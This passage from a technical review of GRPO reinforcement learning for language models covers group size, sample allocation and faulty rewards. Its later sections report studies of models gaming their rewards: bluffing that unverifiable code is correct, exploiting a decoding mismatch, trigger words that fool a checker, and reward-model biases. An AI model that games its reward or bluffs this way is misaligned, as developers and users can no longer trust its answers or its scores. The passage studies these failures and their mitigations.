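Wu and colleagues report that training with two responses achieves 98.1% of the performance of training with sixteen, using 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. That percentage seems to combine average accuracy with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, on which the two settings are almost equal. For average accuracy alone, the figure is about 97%. It also includes what the models could do before training. By the same measure, the untrained models already reach 57% of the performance of the sixteen-response models. Two responses give 94% of the improvement that sixteen give over the untrained model. The average loss is one percentage point, which is small given the eightfold saving in samples.

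The two-response runs also covered more problems per update, so they made only an eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised their learning rate eightfold to compensate. The comparison lacks a sixteen-response run stopped after the same number of samples as the two-response runs, so the table can't show whether small groups use samples more efficiently or whether the last seven-eighths of the samples would have added little at any group size.

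A further test supports the second explanation. Without division by the standard deviation, groups of two, four, eight and sixteen followed similar curves over training time, and the training reward rose with the total number of samples. In another long run on MATH, using new pairs to replace those that agreed allowed the two-response method to overtake sixteen responses in less time.

Small groups may work poorly on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues argue that eight pairs drawn over successive updates are at least as likely to include a right answer as sixteen responses drawn at once, provided the pass rate never drops below its starting value. If the pass rate stays at 1%, the chance is about 15% either way.

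This argument assumes equal numbers of samples, but the numbers in the main experiment were unequal. Over ten passes, each problem got 20 samples in the two-response runs and 160 in the others. At a constant pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 18% with 20 samples and 80% with 160. A lone success also gets a smaller advantage in a pair (1) than in a group of sixteen (3.9).

### The best group size for a fixed number of samples

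Zhou and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed number of samples between prompts and responses. Their analysis of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, as an average over pairs, gives a formula for the error of the gradient. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, later derived an exact version. With B prompts and G responses to each, the mean squared distance between the estimated and true gradients is

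error = c₁ / B + c₂ / (BG) + c₃ / (BG(G − 1))

The three constants measure different sources of noise:

- c₁ is the variation between prompts, each of which has its own true gradient. Only more prompts can reduce this noise.
- c₂ is the variation between responses to the same prompt. It would remain even if the policy's expected reward were known exactly.
- c₃ comes from estimating the expected reward from the other responses in the group.

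Now fix the total number of samples at N = BG. Replacing B with N/G and multiplying by N gives

N × error = c₁G + c₂ + c₃ / (G − 1)

Larger groups increase the first term because they leave room for fewer prompts, and reduce the third because they improve the baseline. The slope is c₁ − c₃ / (G − 1)², which is zero at

best G = 1 + √(c₃ / c₁)

The best group size does not depend on the total number of samples, so a developer with twice the budget should double the number of prompts and keep the group size the same. It also does not depend on the constant c₂, but the choice of group size matters less when c₂ is large, because most of the noise is then the same at every group size.

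Gong and colleagues measured the constants at update 150 on three artificial tasks and two collections of maths problems. To save computation, they used only the parameters in the last four of each model's 28 layers. In all five cases c₂ and c₃ were about equal. The last three columns below follow from their measurements, and give the extra error compared with the best group size:

| Task | c₃ / c₁ | Best G | Extra error, G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 32 |
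|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 20% | 188% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 47% | 1% | 54% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18.1 | 73% | 4% | 2% |
| DAPO maths problems | 507 | 23.5 | 78% | 6% | 0% |

The best group size varies widely between tasks, but for the two maths collections the error barely changes over a broad range of sizes. With groups of eight, the error is within 6% of the minimum on every task except base conversion. With pairs, it is always less than twice the minimum.

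The best group size is difficult to find by training because the error changes little near its minimum. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the GSM8K school maths problems, with 1,024 responses per update and five runs at each group size from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from update 300 to 800, but groups of 16 came very close at two of them, and most differences were not statistically significant. The formula predicts such small differences, since it puts the best size at 18 and the error at 32 only 2% higher.

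They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, once for each combination of group size and budget:

| Samples per update | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 4,096 | 76.9% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

Zhou and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the best group size is 64, or 128 with the largest budget, and suggest that larger models may benefit from larger groups. However, accuracy in the first row falls by almost two points between groups of four and eight, then rises by more than two at sixteen. The formula allows only one minimum in the error, so swings like these are probably due to chance. With 4,096 samples per update, accuracy varies by less than one point across all group sizes.

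### Why the recommendations differ

The studies hold different things constant, so their group sizes of eight, two and 32 are not directly comparable. Leng and colleagues fix the number of prompts, so a larger group always means more data per update. Wu and colleagues fix the number of passes over the problems, so a smaller group means less sampling. Zhou and colleagues fix the number of samples per update, so a larger group means fewer prompts.

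Where the conditions overlap, the results mostly agree. Wu and colleagues used 512 responses per update, whether they grouped them in pairs or in sixteens. With the constants measured on GSM8K and the DAPO problems, pairs give about 1.75 times the error of groups of sixteen. Roughly 900 responses in pairs would match the error of 512 in groups of sixteen, and the experiment had saved far more than that. Pairs can therefore be noisier per sample and still produce nearly as good a model after much less training.

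The formula is less helpful for the offline results. With the number of prompts fixed, a larger group always reduces the error. On GSM8K, the variation between prompts is so small that it would still be a minor part of the error at sixteen responses. If those constants were typical, less reliable labels in the middle of the ranking, rather than gradient noise, would explain why the gains of the preference losses level off at eight responses.

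The error formula also covers only a single update. A less accurate gradient usually slows progress, but the model's final accuracy depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and how well the training problems represent the test problems.

### Changing the group size during training

The constants depend on the policy, so the best group size can change as the policy learns. Zhou and colleagues treat it as fixed for a given model and dataset because their bound uses the largest values the constants could take. In the later measurements, the best size differed between stages of the same run, and the size chosen at the first update tended to be too large for later updates.

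Gong and colleagues therefore estimate it repeatedly, at updates 0, 25 and 50 and then every 50 updates. Each time, the policy answers a separate sample of prompts, and the training program estimates c₁ and c₃ from the resulting gradients. c₁ is hard to estimate because it is tiny compared with the other constants. A simple estimate measures how much the estimated gradients differ between prompts, but most of that difference comes from the responses. With sixteen responses per prompt on GSM8K, this estimate would be about 22 times too large and would give a group size of about 5 instead of 18.

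Subtracting the expected bias makes the estimate of c₁ correct on average, but individual estimates can then be zero or negative. In those cases the formula has no sensible answer, and the program would choose the largest group it allows. The proposed fix is to calculate an upper confidence bound on the error for each possible group size and choose the size with the lowest bound. This helps avoid choosing a size only because its error was underestimated by chance. In training on maths, coding and artificial reasoning tasks, Gong and colleagues report better results than with fixed group sizes, with a modest increase in training time.

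### Giving some problems more samples than others

A single group size also gives easy and hard problems the same number of samples. On more than 28% of the MATH training problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model needed at least eight attempts to produce a correct answer. On some other problems, the model gives both a right and a wrong answer within two attempts, and further samples only refine an existing signal.

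Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, keep the total number of samples fixed and decide one sample at a time which problem should get the next. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, starts with no assumption about a problem's pass rate. After s right and f wrong answers, it estimates the pass rate as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Seven failures in a row, for example, give an estimated success rate of 1/9. The method then chooses the problem where another sample is expected to help the batch most, given the samples still to come. By default, it tries to maximize the smallest reward variance in the batch. A problem whose answers are all right or all wrong has zero variance, so it tends to get the next samples. In an illustration with four problems and sixteen samples, two problems get two samples each and the other two get five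 and seven.

A program can work out these decisions before training and store them in a table. But the table can grow as N^(2B) for N samples and B problems, so the method is practical only for dividing samples among a few problems at a time.

The researchers trained four models on up to four datasets each, adding the method to GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. Accuracy rose in all 42 comparisons. These are the results for GRPO, with equal and adaptive numbers of samples:

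| Model | MATH | GSM8K | CoLoTa | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 42.6% to 48.6% | 83.0% to 86.1% | 50.0% to 58.2% | 41.2% to 43.9% |
| Llama 3B | 35.6% to 39.6% | 73.5% to 75.2% | 54.7% to 58.8% | 31.2% to 37.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 63.2% to 68.0% | 86.4% to 88.9% | 66.5% to 77.7% | 42.1% to 45.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.2% to 57.4% | 77.8% to 77.9% | – | – |

The gain averaged about four points and was larger on datasets whose problems varied more in difficulty. But Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose the default objective after comparing six on the test questions, which biases these figures upward. The largest gain, 11.2 points for Gemma on the commonsense questions of CoLoTa, depends heavily on that choice, since the change with the other five objectives ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.7.

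The gains from adaptive allocation probably don't come from a more accurate gradient. The standard rule for estimating an average with the least error is to sample each problem in proportion to the standard deviation of its contribution. If the length of a response's gradient is unrelated to whether the response is correct, that standard deviation is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. A problem solved half the time should then get five times as many samples as one solved 1% of the time, but adaptive allocation does roughly the reverse.

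The method changes the weight of each problem but not the direction of its expected update, which still runs from the average wrong answer towards the average right one. This is because the method looks only at whether answers are right or wrong, so the right and wrong answers it collects are still typical of the policy's right and wrong answers. With this method, very hard and very easy problems produce a usable group more often, and GRPO gives them more weight as their groups grow. Sampling them more therefore has an effect similar to choosing an objective that favours them. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the policy can learn from them.

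## What happens when the rewards are wrong

More samples give a more accurate gradient, but only for the rewards in use, and those rewards may be wrong.

### The least bad response in a bad group

Subtracting 100 from every reward in the running example doesn't change the advantages, ranks, win rates or pairwise losses, so the update is the same whether A is a good answer or the least bad of four bad ones.

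When rewards are graded but the task also has a pass mark, a failed response can get a positive advantage, which *CoRPO* (2025) treats as a fault. If the pass mark is zero, this happens whenever the response's reward lies between the group mean and zero. It is common early in training and on hard problems, where most attempts fail. The paper proposes a baseline biased towards correctness. In the simplest version, the baseline never falls below the pass mark, so no failed response can have a positive advantage.

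This mainly adds noise. If every response to a prompt fails, the baseline is always the pass mark, and a constant baseline doesn't affect the average gradient. Training pushes all four responses down, but A least, so on average A still gains on the others. Niu and colleagues tried fixed standards of correctness in place of the group mean, using 0.5 for GRPO and 1 for their rank-based method. Performance dropped significantly, the share of responses cut off at the length limit became unstable, and accuracy declined late in training.

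An absolute standard has a lasting effect if it changes the differences between rewards. For example, a developer can give every failed response the same reward, as a right-or-wrong check does, so that the least bad failure gains nothing over the others. This is sensible when partial credit is unreliable, as it can be when a judge model grades wrong answers to maths problems. But if partial credit is accurate, reinforcing the least bad response moves the model towards good ones, and without that credit the model learns nothing from a group in which every response fails.

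### One mistaken reward affects the whole group

Suppose a reward model scores A at 90 instead of 9. As in the earlier GRPO example, A's standardised advantage barely rises, but the gap between B's and D's shrinks from 0.74 to 0.05.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, work out the general case. If one reward r changes by Δ, the group mean moves by Δ/G, and the variance s² becomes

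s² + 2Δ(r − group mean)/G + (G − 1)Δ²/G²

For Δ = 81, the variance is 7.25 + 182.25 + 1,230.19, so the standard deviation rises from 2.7 to 37.7. The gap between the advantages of any two other responses is their reward difference divided by the standard deviation, so it tends to zero as the error grows. The misread response's advantage tends to √(G − 1), and every other advantage tends to −1/√(G − 1). If the error makes the reward too low, the signs are reversed.

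No advantage can exceed √(G − 1), because standardised advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to G. If one advantage is a, the others sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives a² ≤ G − 1.

Without division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, B stays two points ahead of D, but the error raises A's advantage from 4.5 to 65.25 and lowers B's from −0.5 to −20.75. Dividing limits the size of the mistaken update, but it also removes most of the difference between the other responses' advantages.

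Ranks and top-two labels don't change at all in this case, because A was already first. An error that favours a bad response is more harmful. The table shows what happens if the reward model misreads D's 2 as 90, with β = 1 and a top-two split for the all-pairs loss:

| Response | GRPO, true rewards | GRPO | GOPO | All-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | −0.48 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| B | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.67 | −0.21 |
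| C | −0.56 | −0.64 | −2.00 | −0.29 |
| D | −0.93 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

All three methods push D up hardest, but GRPO also makes A, the best response, less likely. GOPO and all-pairs still push A up, since A drops only to second place. For these two methods, misreading D's reward as 900 would have the same effect as misreading it as 90. All-pairs pushes D up four times as hard as A because the policy scores D lowest, and this loss gives the most weight to labels that contradict the policy.

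Ranks are less robust to small errors. Swapping the scores of B and C changes GRPO's update only slightly, but it reverses the direction in which GOPO pushes each response.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also turn a trivial difference in reward into a large advantage. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward is the share of surveyed people who named the suggested item. Suppose one of eight suggestions matches an item that only one person out of 40 named, and the other seven match nothing. The matching suggestion gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. In one run with this reward, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers also controlled length, so the paper presents the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. Dividing by the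 standard deviation of the whole batch instead avoids this amplification.

### Robust baselines and bounded distances

A median is less sensitive to outliers than a mean. *MC-GRPO* (2026) samples one extra response, uses the median reward as the baseline, and leaves out the median response, whose advantage is zero. Training rewards rose faster and fluctuated less than with the mean. The benefit was greatest with groups of two and smaller with groups of four, where the mean estimates the expected reward more accurately.

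A robust baseline doesn't protect the other responses, however. When A is misread as 90, the median is 3.5 and the distances from it are 86.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Dividing by their root mean square, 43.3, again leaves a gap of only 0.05 between B and D. Skipping the division preserves that gap but gives A an advantage of 86.5. Li and colleagues prove that no common divisor can solve both problems, so the outlying distance must be reduced before the division.

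Their method replaces each distance z with

z / √(1 + (z/κ)²)

which is close to z for small distances and never exceeds κ in size. A simplified version with the median as its baseline and κ = 2 turns A's distance of 86.5 into 2.0. The advantages are then 1.65, 0.40, −0.40 and −0.99. With A's true reward of 9, they would be 1.61, 0.42, −0.42 and −1.03, so the misreading hardly matters.

To test the full method, Li and colleagues altered one reward in each of 5,000 saved groups of sixteen. With the largest alteration, more than a hundred times the typical spread within a group, GRPO's normalisation kept 3.6% of the differences between the unaltered responses, a robust baseline alone kept 3.5%, and the bounded distances kept 52%. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often reward models make errors this large.

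They also trained two models on maths problems, comparing their method with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens. The new method had the higher average in all 20 comparisons, with gains of 1.3 to 4.0 points for each combination of model and reward. But it also changes how GSPO computes its clipping ratio. With a learned reward model, the robust advantages alone added 1.0 point, the new ratio alone 2.2, and both together 4.0. Two-thirds of the 1.0-point gain comes from AIME 2025, where the improvement is equivalent to solving one more of the 30 problems. Accuracy also rose with a bounded answer check, whose rewards can't contain extreme outliers, so protection from outliers probably explains only part of the improvement.

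### Weighting rewards by their reliability

An outlying reward may be correct, since one response may really be much better than the others. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, therefore give every response a second score and use its disagreement with the training score to decide how far to trust the reward. A response gets a weight of 1 if the disagreement is normal. If the training score exceeds the second score by more than the normal amount, the weight falls exponentially towards zero as the excess grows.

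The weights affect the update in three ways. A low-weight response has less influence on the group's baseline and gets a smaller advantage, and a low average weight shrinks the whole group's update. If every reward in a group looks doubtful, the policy therefore barely changes. Relative weights alone couldn't achieve this, because they stay the same when every weight is halved.

Suppose a group of eight has one high reward and seven zeros, and the high reward gets a weight of 0.01. The advantages depend on where the weight enters:

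| Use of the weight | Suspicious response | Each other response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Applied after normalising | 0.03 | −0.38 |
| Applied in the mean and standard deviation, and again afterwards | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| STAR-GRPO, largest possible values | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Reducing the suspicious response's own advantage after normalising leaves the damage to the others in place.

In one experiment, a software mismatch caused the reward model to score different text from what the policy had written. GRPO exploited this mismatch, raising the faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6, and its responses reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235. STAR-GRPO raised the score of the correctly decoded text from 3.1 to 4.9, but it was trained on that score, so exploiting the mismatch would not have increased its reward. Its average weights also stayed above 0.98, which suggests that most of the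 difference between the two results came from the corrected reward.

The other experiment is a better test because both methods trained on the same reward. GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers against a rubric, and STAR-GRPO used a second model's grades, given without the rubric, only to set the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, then judged the results:

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
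|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO scored lower than GRPO on the reward it trained on and higher with the independent judge, as expected if it exploited the training judge less. But it also had information from a second judge that GRPO lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from how the weights enter the calculation.

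### Honest attempts, bluffs and admitting ignorance

A reward can also be wrong because it credits something that nobody checks. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that must say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. Tests can't confirm that a program is correct, but the model gets a reward of b for that answer anyway. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is therefore a bluff that always receives b. An honest attempt receives r if the program fails on the given input, which happens with probability p.

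With mean-centred advantages, the average advantage of a bluff in a group with k bluffs among n responses is

((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

Training should therefore favour honesty when pr/b is above 1 and bluffing when it is below. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with groups of eight responses and no division by the standard deviation. Their seven conditions covered logic puzzles, code, and school maths with the option to answer "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest answers.

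Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered because practice raised p. On the easier logic puzzles, where p started at 0.77, all four runs at pr/b = 0.95 ended with 68% to 85% of attempts honest. Four control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all collapsed. Rewarding honest attempts too much caused a different error. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

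Dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold. For the easier logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that it would fall to about r = b, or pr/b = 0.77, but they did not train a model with the division to test this. The threshold would fall because the division removes information about how much an attempt wins or loses by. If b = 1 and r = 1.1, a group of four bluffs and four successful attempts gives each attempt an advantage of +1 and each bluff −1. If all four attempts fail, the signs reverse but the size stays the same, although an attempt now loses by 1 instead of winning by 0.1. When the model reliably succeeds on most puzzles and reliably fails on the rest, more groups favour attempts than bluffs.

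Dividing by the standard deviation helps honesty in this task, but it can encourage guessing when the safe answer is "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. Answering has a positive average reward only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% for λ = 9. But if one of eight responses gives an answer and the other seven abstain, the answer's standardised advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Training on such groups therefore favours answering when the chance of being right is above 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov credit this result to Che and colleagues (2026).

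Without the division, the size of the penalty does matter. A model that answered 70% of maths problems correctly had a threshold of λ = 2.34. After training with a penalty of a quarter of the threshold, it abstained on 1% to 3% of test problems, and at four times the threshold it abstained on at least 99%. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94% because its accuracy improved during training.

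### Combining several rewards

Developers often add a second reward, for example for brevity, and must decide whether to add the rewards before or after standardising them. Suppose one of eight responses is right but long, four are brief but wrong, and three are neither right nor brief. If the program adds the rewards first, the right response and each brief one score 1 and get the same advantage, 0.77. If it standardises each reward separately and then adds the results, the right response gets 1.65, each brief one gets 0.62, and the rest get −1.38. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPO, which uses the second method and then standardises the sum, keeping these proportions.

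Normalising each reward separately favours the rarer success, but it still reinforces brief wrong answers. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study this with a simple model of two strategies. One always earns the easy reward, and the other pursues the main goal but sometimes earns nothing. They prove that if a rule treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one, average GRPO updates eventually lead to the easy strategy, whatever the starting policy.

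They then trained Qwen3 models on hard maths problems with two different second rewards. One was for responses under 200 tokens, and the other was for negative final answers, which are correct on only about 5% of the problems. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model solved a test problem in at least one of four attempts:

| Training reward | With brevity | Length in tokens | With negative answers |
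|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Sum, then standardised | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Sum, mean-centred only | 21.2% | 9 | 3.9% |
| Standardised separately, then added | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Second reward paid only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

Whether the rewards were added before or after normalising made almost no difference. Giving the second reward a small weight helped in one of the two cases, and on the 1.7-billion-parameter model it helped in neither. One reason it didn't help more is that when no response in a group is right, the combined rewards are 0.1 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that gap count as much as a gap of 1.

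The last row shows the method of Li and colleagues. A wrong response gets no reward, a correct one gets half the maximum, and a correct one that also meets the second goal gets the maximum. To decide which reward should come first, they briefly train a separate model on each and choose the reward that changes the policy least. This procedure chose correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a reward can change the policy very little and still be wrong.

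Making one reward depend on another doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues combined correctness with correct formatting, which don't conflict in the same way. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 63.2 overall with the sum of the two rewards, 63.3 with GDPO, and only 54.3 with the product of the rewards, which is zero unless a response earns both. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the three methods scored within 1.2 points of one another. When a policy rarely earns both rewards, the product gives it little to learn from, while the method of Li and colleagues still rewards correctness on its own.

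### Random errors and shared biases

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes any error that is the same for every response. Independent random errors remain, but they have no consistent direction. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the effect of normally distributed errors on one group. The error in each mean-centred reward is that response's own error minus the group's average error, so in a group of G responses its variance is 1 − 1/G times that of the original error. In a group of eight, a response whose true reward is one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage with the wrong sign 14% of the time if the errors are as widely spread as the true rewards, and 1.6% of the time if they are half as widely spread. Responses closer to the mean get the wrong sign more often.

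Over many groups, random reward errors mostly slow learning. Suppose a check rejects right answers at rate f and accepts wrong ones at rate g, independently of anything else in the responses. The average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − f − g. With rates of 10% and 20%, mean-centred training keeps 70% of its signal, and the average update points in the same direction. The direction reverses only if the check accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that the policy update should correct for random errors, whereas most earlier work tried to make the reward model more robust. If the error rates are the same everywhere and rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, rescaling the rewards to restore the gap is equivalent to raising the learning rate.

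An error that depends on a feature of the response is different, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a check wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python". Training collapsed when the check accepted these answers every time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. The bluffing threshold may explain the result at 50%, because a trigger that works half the time earns less reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem the policy solves more than half the time.

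*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect checks, similarly concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, while wrong acceptances that the policy can find and reproduce lead to a plateau or collapse. The review rates this evidence as strong only in a narrow set of settings. It also warns that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts training results, and cites a checklist judge that trained better policies than specialised reward models did, despite being less accurate. The earlier win-rate experiments fit the review's conclusion about errors. Random flips in Pref-GRPO's verdicts did little harm, but the policy in the debate experiment quickly exploited its pairwise judge's consistent preferences.

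It is hard to tell from the rewards alone whether errors are shared within a group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compares how often every response in a group gets the same verdict with how often this would happen if all verdicts were independent and had the same probability of being positive. But differences in problem difficulty also produce unanimous groups. Even with a perfect check, such groups are far more common when half the problems are easy and half are hard than when the policy solves every problem half the time. The paper therefore treats the gap as descriptive. It also recomputes the advantages with different checks and counts how many change sign, which measures disagreement between checks but misses any error they share.

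STAR-GRPO has the same limit. Tian and colleagues prove that no test based on the difference between a response's two scores can detect an error that adds the same amount to both. Robust baselines don't help either, because a bias that favours many responses doesn't produce outliers.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show how far such a bias can spread. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with groups of sixteen responses and mean-centred advantages. In counselling conversations, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's scores kept rising, but scores on separate benchmarks eventually fell.

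Their remedy brings in information from outside the reward model. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 responses, looks for suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and may write a new penalty. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for each penalty that applies. The table gives benchmark scores near the end of training:

| Training | Counselling | Creative writing |
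|---|---|---|
| Reward model only, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward model only, late average | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| With penalties, late average | 3.84 | 60.8 |

Retraining the reward model on the patterns that this process had found did not prevent the problem, and the penalties still improved results afterwards.

The timing of the penalties matters because advantages are relative to the group. While only some of the sixteen stories contain "galactic", a penalty lowers the advantage of those that do. Once all sixteen contain it, the penalty lowers every reward by 0.5 and the advantages stay the same. The policy can then unlearn the habit only if it happens to generate a story without the word.
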